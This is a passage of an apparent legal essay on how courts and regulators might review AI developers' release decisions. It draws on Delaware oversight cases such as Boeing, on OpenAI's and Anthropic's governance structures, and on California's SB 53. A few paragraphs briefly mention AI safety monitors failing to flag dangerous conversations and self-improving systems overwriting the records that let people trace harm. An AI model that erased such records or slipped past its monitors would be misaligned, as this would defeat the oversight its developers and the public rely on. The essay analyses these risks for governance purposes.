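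The theory explains why courts would defer even to directors who know no more about business than the judge does. It is less able to explain the treatment of trustees, who invest other people's money and look equally foolish when an investment fails. English courts protected trustees only if they bought from a short list of approved investments, at first just government bonds. A trustee who bought anything else had to cover any loss. American courts initially adopted this approach. Rachlinski concludes that courts succumbed to hindsight bias in trust law, and suggests that judges notice the bias more readily in jurors than in themselves.

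That explanation does not fit Delaware well, because its Court of Chancery decides company cases without a jury and still applies the business judgment rule. A simpler explanation is that courts wanted trustees to be cautious and directors to take risks. If so, hindsight bias is one reason for the rule but probably not the main one. The people an AI model might injure would presumably want its developer to behave more like a trustee.

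Outcome bias is a bigger problem for using the rule as a model. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told people the odds and asked them to rate other people's decisions, such as a doctor's choice to operate. People rated the same decision lower if it had turned out badly, even without misjudging the probability. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, describes how hindsight bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident must have been careless.

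A process reviewer has to judge fault, and hindsight bias distorts that judgment. The one-page summary that Larch's chief executive read might look efficient after an uneventful release, but it would look reckless after an attack. A reviewer of the process does not have to estimate the chance of an attack, but knowing that one happened can still affect the reviewer's opinion of the people involved.

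Narrow questions help reduce hindsight bias. An attack doesn't change whether the summary gave the margin of error, but it may change a reviewer's view of whether the chief executive inquired "adequately". The gross negligence standard probably helps too, since a bad outcome would have to make a reasonable process look terrible, not just mediocre. Courts can also find fault with a process when there has been no disaster, as in *Van Gorkom*, where the Trans Union shareholders had received 48% more than the market price.

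The probable-cause experiments count against the strongest version of Rachlinski's theory. If detailed rules can keep an outcome from affecting a ruling, deference is not the only remedy for hindsight bias, and courts could review decisions on their merits where they have enough rules to apply. Courts do not have enough rules for AI releases. For example, no body of case law establishes how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

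A specific safety framework could supply part of what is missing. If Larch had published its limit of two, a result of 1.8 would be under the limit whether or not an attack followed. Under the actual wording, a jury could easily find 1.8 times "significant" after an attack, but would be less likely to if nothing had happened. Vague wording that protects a developer in ordinary times may therefore count against it after a catastrophe.

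### Records made before anyone knew

A record from before the release is more reliable than memory, because witnesses who now know about the attack have the same trouble as jurors in recalling how likely it used to seem. If the company wrote a dated note estimating the chance of an attack at 0.5%, with a range and reasons, the reviewer can at least tell what the company believed.

A written estimate does not settle whether the belief behind it was reasonable. Larch could write down 0.5% because that figure permits the launch. The reviewer would still need to see the test results, the margin of error and any higher estimates that other staff had made. If a developer also wrote down how its estimate might be wrong, it would be doing something close to the exercise that reduced hindsight bias in the laboratory. However, no experiment here shows that reading someone else's list has the same effect.

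The earlier calculation can also show the value of a record. Suppose careful developers leave a good record of 90% of their releases and careless developers of 30%, and that within each group harm is equally likely whether the record is good or poor. Of the 9 harmful releases by careful developers, about 8.1 would have good records, compared with 1.5 of the 5 by careless developers. A good record therefore lowers the chance of carelessness after a harmful release from 36% to about 16%, while a poor one raises it to about 80%, so in this example the record is stronger evidence about carelessness than the harm is.

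All of that holds only if careless developers find it hard to produce a good record. If paper compliance lets them produce one as often as careful developers do, the chance of carelessness stays at 36% whatever the file contains. So a reviewer should give most weight to the parts that are hard to fake, such as raw trial data, messages sent at the time and evidence that a warning changed a launch date.

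Reviewers need to take particular care with warnings, because an attack makes the one that came true stand out. In the Duluth experiment, a city memorandum recommended hiring an operator, but it also listed car accidents and boat collisions among the bridge's hazards. A juror who knew about the flood would pick out that risk more readily than a committee member considering all the hazards beforehand. Similarly, the request for three more weeks at Larch would seem prescient after an attack. If the head of testing had asked for extra time before each of the last ten releases, and the extra tests had never found anything, the chief executive had less reason to treat this request differently. If it was the first such request in three years, ignoring it was much worse. The reviewer can tell these cases apart only if Larch kept its records of the releases that went well.

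With those records, a regulator could also review some decisions before anyone knows how they turned out. It could pick releases at random soon after launch and have assessors grade the process behind each one. If one of those releases later led to harm, a court would have an assessment that the outcome could not have influenced. The assessors might still be too lenient, as the Duluth planning committee perhaps was, but the court could compare their grades for that release with their grades for the others.

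## Boeing: the duty to oversee safety

The business judgment rule protects decisions, but many disasters follow from something the directors never discussed. Trans Union's board met and voted, but if engineers know about a dangerous fault and the board never hears of it, a court has no decision to review. Delaware law addresses such cases through the duty of oversight. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious legal and safety risks to them, and they must respond when a warning arrives.

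### From doctors' fees to ice cream

The modern duty comes from a case about Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors sent it patients whose treatment the government paid for. Federal law bans payment for such referrals. Prosecutors charged the company in 1994, and it paid about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

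In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage". Chancellor William Allen read that remark narrowly in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). He wrote that directors may assume employees are honest, but they cannot make informed judgments without information, so they must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. The system's level of detail is a matter for their business judgment. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to have a reporting system, would show the bad faith that liability requires.

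Caremark's directors passed this test easily, even though their case produced the best-known statement of the duty. The company had a guide to contracts with doctors, which lawyers reviewed about once a year, as well as an internal audit plan and, from 1993, an ethics hotline. Experts had told the board that the contracts were lawful but open to challenge. Allen thought the directors had probably done nothing wrong. He called the claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement that gave the company some new compliance procedures and no money.

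The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Shareholders sued the directors and lost, because the bank had a working compliance programme and the directors had no warning that it was failing. The court held that directors breach their duty of oversight if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

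Both branches require bad faith, so the court treated a breach as disloyalty, which an exculpation clause does not cover. If carelessness were enough, shareholders could describe any problem the board had missed as an oversight failure and get around the clause. Allen had also argued that no director of a large company can know everything its staff do.

Few oversight claims succeeded before *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. The case arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, one of America's largest ice cream makers. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion, the company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. The contamination was linked to three deaths, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019).

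According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board minutes did not show that the directors ever heard about them. Blue Bell answered that it had safety manuals and that inspectors visited its plants. The court replied that none of this showed the directors themselves had tried to monitor food safety. An ice cream company cannot survive if its ice cream makes people ill, so the risk was "mission critical", and the lack of any board-level system for monitoring it was enough to infer bad faith.

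That reply matters when a company complies only on paper. Blue Bell had plenty of procedures, but they did not get bad news to the people in charge. Larch's missing margin of error is the same kind of failure.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s, which could push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions. It added software to counter this by pushing the nose down, but the software relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar fault, killing another 157. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) puts the cost to Boeing at more than $20 billion.

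Whether the software should have relied on one sensor is a question of substance, and the Delaware Court of Chancery did not decide it. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled only on whether the shareholders' claim against the directors could go ahead. She had to take their allegations as true, unless the company records before her contradicted them. The complaint alleged the following failures before the first crash:

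- No board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk, but mostly financial risk.
- Safety was not a regular item at board meetings. When the directors discussed the 737 MAX, they concentrated on production and cost.
- No rule required managers to report to the board on safety. They did so when they chose, and their reports were mostly favourable.
- Employees' safety complaints went to managers and had no established route to the board.

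The directors held their first call about the Lion Air crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. According to the complaint, they treated the crash mainly as a problem of publicity and legal exposure, and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019, the month before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, they considered an internal investigation but postponed it.

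Zurn held that the complaint supported both branches of the claim. The first four failures closely resembled Blue Bell's. The Lion Air crash was a red flag that the directors could not have missed, and the complaint supported an inference that they knew their response fell short. She also found evidence of bad faith in their later statements. David Calhoun, the lead independent director, had told journalists that the board met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the aircraft. The records contradicted his account, and Zurn inferred from the discrepancy that the board knew what it should have been doing.

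The worry about hindsight is fairly weak for this ruling, since most of the alleged failures were plain facts about committees and agendas. The claim about the response to Lion Air depends even less on hindsight, because the directors already knew about the first crash when they decided what to do. It is harder to say whether a judge would have inferred bad faith from the same agendas if no aircraft had crashed, and no court would have had to decide, since nobody would have sued.

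### Who paid, and what changed

In November 2021, the parties agreed to settle before trial for $237.5 million. The shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, explained why at the approval hearing, transcribed in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2022). He said it would have been very difficult to prove that directors acted in bad faith before the first crash. The claim about the months between the crashes was stronger. But if the directors were liable only for failing to ground the aircraft after the Lion Air crash, the damages would have been far below $20 billion, because Boeing would have had to pay to ground and repair it anyway.

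Insurers paid the whole sum. Boeing's policies for directors and officers covered up to $550 million, more than the most likely defendants could have paid themselves. Two shareholders objected that the directors should contribute personally or express contrition. Zurn said the wish was understandable but that the directors had "not been held liable". The sum was still the largest recovery from an oversight claim in Delaware.

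The settlement was about 1.2% of Boeing's loss, close to the 1% that Spamann considered as a possible level of partial liability. But Spamann's proposal was meant to affect directors' incentives, and these directors paid nothing. The money went to Boeing, because a derivative suit recovers the company's losses. The families of the 346 people who died had to bring their own claims.

Boeing also agreed to change how its board handled safety. It would add a director with experience in aerospace or product safety, keep at least three such directors, and appoint only independent directors to its safety committee. The chief aerospace safety officer would report to the full board at least twice a year. An ombudsperson programme would run for five years and the other measures for at least four. Friedlander thought a trial could not have produced these changes, and Zurn agreed that a verdict would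 not have brought governance reform.

In January 2024, less than two years after the hearing, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next month, an expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and its other staff over safety culture. One accident cannot show that the reforms failed, and changing how a company builds planes takes longer than changing who sits on a committee. But the settlement could guarantee only that certain people would meet and receive certain reports.

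### Business risk and broken laws

Courts have been much less willing to find an oversight failure when a company has only lost money. In the 2009 Citigroup case, the alleged red flags included falling house prices and failing lenders. The Court of Chancery held that these were signs of a worsening market, not of wrongdoing inside the bank. The directors' duty to watch for illegal conduct did not require them to predict the market. Boards ordinarily decide how much risk to take, and judges who held directors liable for missing the crash would be reviewing the substance of those decisions.

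The SolarWinds case came closer to a safety failure. Hackers tampered with the company's software updates in 2020 and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders alleged that the full board had gone more than two years without a report on cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022, and the Supreme Court affirmed. Two committees were responsible for cybersecurity, so the board had not utterly failed to set up a system, even if the system was poor. The company had not broken the law, and nothing suggested that the directors had acted in bad faith.

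*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that the decision leaves some room for claims where no law was broken. The risk would have to be widespread and central to the business, and industry standards or official guidance would have to point to a duty to act. The court said it would take "an extreme hypothetical". A model that helps someone build a biological weapon might qualify, but shareholders would be relying on an exception that no Delaware court has yet used against a board.

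A statute that makes developers follow their own safety frameworks, as California's does, gives shareholders a more conventional argument. Suppose Larch's framework is voluntary and the board learns that the company has skipped a promised test. The directors can say they weighed the test against three weeks of delay and chose to launch. Once the law requires Larch to follow its framework, skipping the test is illegal and that defence fails. The directors also need a way to learn whether the company is complying. An internal memo reporting a breach becomes a red flag about legal compliance, which courts take more seriously than a warning about business risk.

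Directors' exposure still depends on how the framework is worded. If Larch had published a limit of 2, directors who saw a result of 2.1 and approved the release anyway would know they were breaking a legally binding promise. But if the framework says "significantly help", they can get advice that 2.1 is not significant and rely on it in good faith. Caremark's board was in much the same position, because experts had called its contestable contracts lawful. So the threat of oversight claims gives directors a personal reason to prefer vague frameworks, in addition to the company's wish to avoid fines.

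The strength of that reason depends on the likely damages. California's fines alone are hardly worth suing over. A derivative suit would become serious if the breach also led to lost customers, a forced withdrawal of the model or large payments to victims. Even then, the shareholders would have to prove bad faith, and insurers might pay.

### Officers and records

Directors rarely see the raw results of a safety test, but senior managers often do. In the McDonald's case in January 2023, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own area and pass red flags up to the board. *2024 Caremark Developments*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum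 on Corporate Governance, notes that an officer may also have to report an "egregious red flag" from outside that area.

At Larch, the duty would fall on the chief executive and, if the post counts as a corporate office, on the head of testing. Either would probably breach it by deliberately leaving out the margin of error so that the board would not delay the launch, but not by summarising carelessly.

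Suing an officer is still difficult. In a derivative suit, shareholders must first ask the board to bring the claim, unless they can show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. In Boeing, the claim against the directors survived because a majority of them faced a substantial likelihood of liability. Zurn dismissed the claim against the officers because the shareholders had not shown that the directors were unable to decide impartially whether to sue them. In the McDonald's case, the court found in March 2023 that the directors had responded to the warnings. It then also dismissed the claim against the head of human resources, because the board was fit to decide whether to sue him.

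Shareholders also need evidence before they file, since a general accusation of bad faith will not survive a motion to dismiss. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 600,000 pages this way, including directors' emails. Gaps in the records can matter as much as their contents, because a court may infer that a board whose minutes never mention safety did not discuss it. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) suggests that documenting oversight in a form the company can give shareholders may be even more important for litigation than the oversight itself. This is sensible legal advice, but it also encourages boards to create a record of oversight without doing much to oversee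 safety.

Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and they can normally get only formal documents such as minutes, papers given to the board and annual financial statements. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce an equivalent. To get anything else, such as emails, shareholders must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. The same legislation made it easier for companies to protect deals with insiders from challenge. In February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the provisions on insider deals and their application to past transactions, but the case did not concern access to records.

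The change probably does little harm to claims under the first branch, because minutes and board papers should show whether the directors ever discussed safety. But it makes knowledge harder to prove. Larch's shareholders could see the one-page summary if it went to the board, but they would not normally see the messages in which somebody decided to drop the margin of error. A company would also find those messages the hardest evidence to stage.

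### Oversight claims about AI

By May 2026, no court had decided an oversight claim about AI. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, expects the existing doctrine to be adequate for such claims. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), he argues that AI changes how directors prove good faith but not what the law requires of them. Many companies now use AI to detect fraud, screen complaints and monitor compliance, so software partly determines which warnings reach the board. Directors don't have to understand how the software works, but they must check that someone has tested it and reviews it periodically, and that serious problems reach them.

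The second branch is harder to apply when the monitor is an AI, because directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the software never produced. Matera argues that signs of a faulty monitor can themselves be red flags. Suppose Larch uses an AI system to scan conversations for attempts to make weapons, and its alerts fall from 400 a month to 40 while outside researchers keep finding dangerous conversations it missed. The directors are not at fault for the missed conversations, but if they know about the falling alerts and the researchers' findings and do nothing, a court could infer bad faith.

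Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* makes a more aggressive argument about recursive self-improvement. It defines this as a process in which a system makes lasting changes to the way it improves itself, each round makes it better at doing so, and people approve few of the changes. Such a system can overwrite the records that would let anyone trace a harmful result to a decision. Companies could keep permanent logs and require human approval, but both cost money and slow the work down. By the essay's reasoning, leaving out these safeguards is a deliberate choice, which makes bad faith easier to argue.

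That step is weaker than it looks, because saving money on monitoring is deliberate but so is nearly every budget decision, and Allen left the detail of a reporting system to the directors' business judgment. The essay concedes that poor governance alone would not be enough. Its strongest case is one in which directors go ahead with a design without demanding controls, after advisers have told them it would make the system impossible to monitor. The essay also suggests that a logistics firm whose scheduling software rewrites its own code might make a cleaner test case than an AI laboratory. This seems doubtful after SolarWinds, since California's law would not cover such a firm and a court could easily treat the failure as business risk.

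To avoid that result, the Stanford essay advises company lawyers to present the control of self-improving systems to the board as a matter of legal compliance and safety, not efficiency. This advice also creates the evidence that shareholders would later use. The essay accepts that a board that was never told about its duties under California's law has a governance problem, while one that was told and ignored them has a bad-faith problem. Directors therefore have some reason to prefer not to be told. The first branch weakens that reason, because a board with no reporting system for a central safety risk can be liable for its ignorance. But the SolarWinds directors escaped liability with two committees and very little reporting, so a developer's board might escape it with a short safety report that left out the difficult parts.

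## The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters state a social purpose and whose directors may give up profit to pursue it. Investors do not appoint the body that chooses most or all of each company's directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) identifies only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where self-appointed guardians of a mission could override investors in this way.

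### What Delaware law already gives these directors

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. As Fried and Reiter point out, neither the statute nor any court has explained how to balance them. A board could give each interest a third of the weight, or give the shareholders' interests 20% and the others 40% each.

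The statute protects balancing decisions with a test very like the business judgment rule. Directors meet their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". With that last condition, the legislature has kept a check on these decisions similar to the rationality check that Eisenberg defends.

Even directors who fail the test will usually owe no damages. Unless they have a conflict of interest, a failure to balance properly does not normally count as bad faith or disloyalty, so an exculpation clause covers it. This protection applies only to balancing and does not excuse a failure of oversight or a knowing breach of the law.

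Only shareholders can sue over a balancing decision, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Directors owe no duty under the statute to the people their company affects, so someone injured with the help of an AI model could not sue them under it.

This makes a large difference at Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, when a 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. At the offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), about 24,000 shares, worth about $2 million, would now be enough. A shareholder can therefore sue much more easily, though the suit is no easier to win, and may well complain that the board was too cautious.

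### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a PBC, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint every director. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, agreed not to object as long as OpenAI met a list of conditions.

One condition, which goes further than ordinary PBC law, is that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) expressly rules out considering shareholders' financial interests. Under the charter, directors who follow this rule are not liable for doing so. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, called the rule a "critical foundational requirement".

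The attorneys general also insisted that the Foundation keep its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit its release. If Larch had such a committee, the committee could do either one even with a result of 1.8, which is below the published limit of two.

The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* names Zico Kolter as chair in October 2025. The conditions listed by Delaware News (2025) also required at least one other Foundation director to be off that board within a year. In April 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors still sat on both boards.

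The mission-only rule gives a process reviewer something definite to look for. If the board papers for a release decision contain a revenue forecast, the reviewer can ask why it is there without judging how dangerous the model is. But the mission is broad enough that many commercial arguments can be framed in its terms. A director who wants to launch before a competitor can argue, perhaps sincerely, that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead.

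Enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general. Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, the means or the political influence to do it well. Shareholders have little reason to sue over a reckless release that made them money.

The committee also depends on what managers tell it, and its veto is of little use if it learns about a problem only after the launch. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026).

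### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. No rule requires its directors to consider only this mission on safety questions, so they may weigh profit when deciding on a release, as in any other decision.

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are meant to be financially disinterested and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that one of the five trustee positions was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus.

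The trust's majority on the board is recent and has been fragile. Kingston cites Anthropic's announcement on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), reports that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

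The trustees also cannot veto a release. They receive advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but otherwise have to work through the directors they appoint. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's advisers called this a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not disclosed how large the majority had to be.

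The listing moved power towards the founders. A company owned by the seven co-founders now holds a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. That vote elects three directors, while the trust still chooses the other four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. If that reading is right, the trust's independence depends on people whose wealth is largely in Anthropic shares.

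### Do shares, competitors and deadlines create a conflict?

Both protections in Delaware's statute depend on directors having no conflict of interest. Since 2020 the statute has partly defined what counts as a conflict. Owning shares in a PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary company. This makes sense in most corporate disputes, because shares give directors the same interests as the people they serve.

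A safety decision can benefit shareholders at everyone else's expense. Suppose Larch is worth $200 billion and its chief executive owns 2%. Launching now would add $2 billion to the company's value, but it carries a 0.5% chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of harm and bankrupts Larch. The risk of bankruptcy costs shareholders $1 billion on average, so their expected gain is $1 billion, including $20 million for the chief executive. The victims could recover at most the company's $200 billion, leaving $800 billion unpaid, an average loss of $4 billion. Because the chief executive and the shareholders both gain from the launch, there would be no conflict of interest under company law, even though the launch is a terrible decision for society.

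The figures are invented, but real shareholdings can be large. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 estimate that each of Anthropic's founders owned slightly less than 2% of the company, a stake then worth about $7 billion.

Competition and spending commitments add to the pressure. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to develop AI that improves itself. Zinner reports that its contractual commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure, include about $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026. The stock offering and a private share sale brought in about $117 billion, so the company can pay this year's bills without rushing out any particular model. But its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, and it will need models that sell to meet them.

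The case for keeping deference is that these pressures are normal. Most directors own shares, and every company has competitors. If either were enough to remove deference, courts might have to review the merits of every release under the entire fairness test. Most people who understand frontier models well have also worked for the companies that build them, which pay partly in shares. Excluding these people could leave the decision to others who cannot tell when managers are misleading them.

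Fried and Reiter add that directors with no money at stake can do damage too. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced that they would stop sales in Israeli-controlled territory. In the dispute that followed, the parent company, Unilever, lost billions of dollars in market value and then gave the Israeli licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream. At OpenAI, the directors who dismissed Altman nearly destroyed the company. Altman stayed, while most of those directors and several safety-minded researchers left. Two cases are not much evidence, and Fried and Reiter allow that OpenAI's directors may have acted for reasons other than safety. Still, the directors in both cases had no financial conflict and do not seem to have achieved what they wanted.

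Whether shareholdings count as a conflict of interest should depend on whom the reviewer is protecting. When shareholders sue, there is no good reason to treat ordinary shareholdings as a conflict. A regulator acting for the public has more reason to, because the law on directors' conflicts developed to protect shareholders. A bonus tied to a launch date is worse than an ordinary shareholding, since it gives an executive a financial reason to ignore a request for more testing. Competitive pressure is better treated as a question of care. A reviewer can check whether the developer at least worked out what it would lose by delaying, as a court could with Pritzker's deadline in *Van Gorkom*.

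A regulator that finds a conflict of interest does not have to decide on the release itself. It could defer to the company only if fully informed people with no financial stake had approved the release. Fan and Nguyen propose a related change to corporate law that would require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. OpenAI's committee is closer to this kind of check than Anthropic's trust, because it can stop a release. But the Foundation owns 26% of the business and its directors decide which causes receive the money, so they have some interest in profit. Anthropic's trustees have no such interest, but they don't decide on releases.

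### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its four commitments. The companies agreed on dates for them in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

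| Commitment | Date | Evidence for a process reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Test results and monitoring logs from before a release |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 | A dated list of problems and repairs |
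| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work | An outsider's opinion, formed before anyone knows of any harm |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from the teams and auditors | A meeting by 31 January 2027, as an aim | Papers and minutes showing what reached the directors |

The board committee could matter most in court, since shareholders of Blue Bell and Boeing complained that those boards had no such committee. A committee that receives an auditor's report also can't easily deny knowing what was in it. If Larch's auditor wrote that summaries for the chief executive left out margins of error, and the next summary left them out again, the directors would have ignored a red flag.

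The commitments are voluntary, and the one on the board committee is the weakest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, so a board that let the commitments lapse would not be breaking the law. Shareholders would therefore face the same difficulty as in the SolarWinds case. None of the four commitments sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model.

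Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. Larch could hire the consultants who designed its testing procedure and ask them only whether the head of testing writes an assessment before each release. They would answer yes, and their report would be favourable. A reviewer should therefore read the auditor's instructions before the conclusions, and ask who else the auditor works for.

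### When an AI has done the analysis

Delaware's protection for directors who rely on officers and experts was written with people in mind, and it is less clear how it applies when the analysis comes from an AI. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* that courts defer to directors because directors make their decisions themselves. In their view, deference remains justified if AI tools inform human judgment, but if the tools replace it, the rule protects "not discretion, but abdication". They also warn that the EU AI Act's heavy documentation requirements could lead to oversight that is only for show.

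Better Boards' *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) summarises a May 2026 lecture on Australian law in which Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, reached a similar view. Australian directors may rely on information that a person prepared, provided they assess it independently. An AI is not a person, and directors may be unable to assess its output if they cannot tell what data or reasoning produced it. Australia's business judgment rule also requires a rational belief, which courts have taken to mean one based on an arguable process of reasoning. Bell thought it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted an AI's recommendation could rely on the rule. He also noted a suggestion that directors might sometimes have to use AI to be properly informed.

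Both works address companies that use AI, not developers deciding whether to release a model. Some of the argument applies to developers too, since a Larch director who cannot explain why 1.8 was acceptable has not exercised judgment, whoever wrote the analysis. Developers can do more than most companies to check the tool, because they have specialists and can test it on cases where they know the answer. But unlike at an ordinary company, the tool may be an earlier version of the model under review, or even the same one, and could share its faults. An analysis by the model itself should count for little until a person or an unrelated system has checked it against the raw data.

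AI analysis can leave a better record than human analysis. If an AI wrote Larch's one-page summary, a reviewer with the saved instructions and drafts could see whether the tool dropped the margin of error by itself or someone told it to. But the company has to keep those records. Bell mentioned a Delaware case in which a chief executive followed ChatGPT's advice against his lawyers' warnings and then deleted the conversations.

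The same tools make it easier to comply only on paper. In a few minutes, an AI can write several pages of balanced reasons for a release, including objections that nobody raised and replies that nobody considered. A reviewer could then tell little from a polished file about whether the developer had been careful. The reviewer might learn more by asking each director, without the file in front of them, why they had thought the model was safe enough.

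## GPT-5.3-Codex and California's duty to follow one's own framework

California made developers' safety frameworks legally binding on 1 January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. Five weeks later OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework, based on a disputed reading of one row of a table.

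### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Such a developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

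The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it manages risks from using models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and can change them as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully weaken a promise it no longer wants to keep, if it does so before breaking it.

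Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a release that breaches a framework for three months is one violation or many. Even the penalties for several violations would be small for OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion, according to Gallagher.

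SB 53 also creates evidence that a process reviewer could use. A large developer that releases a new model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outsiders took part in them. It must also give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, and pass their reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. According to its shareholders, Boeing had no such channel.

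### An exception for statements, not for conduct

One defence in the Act resembles the business judgment rule. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also must not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

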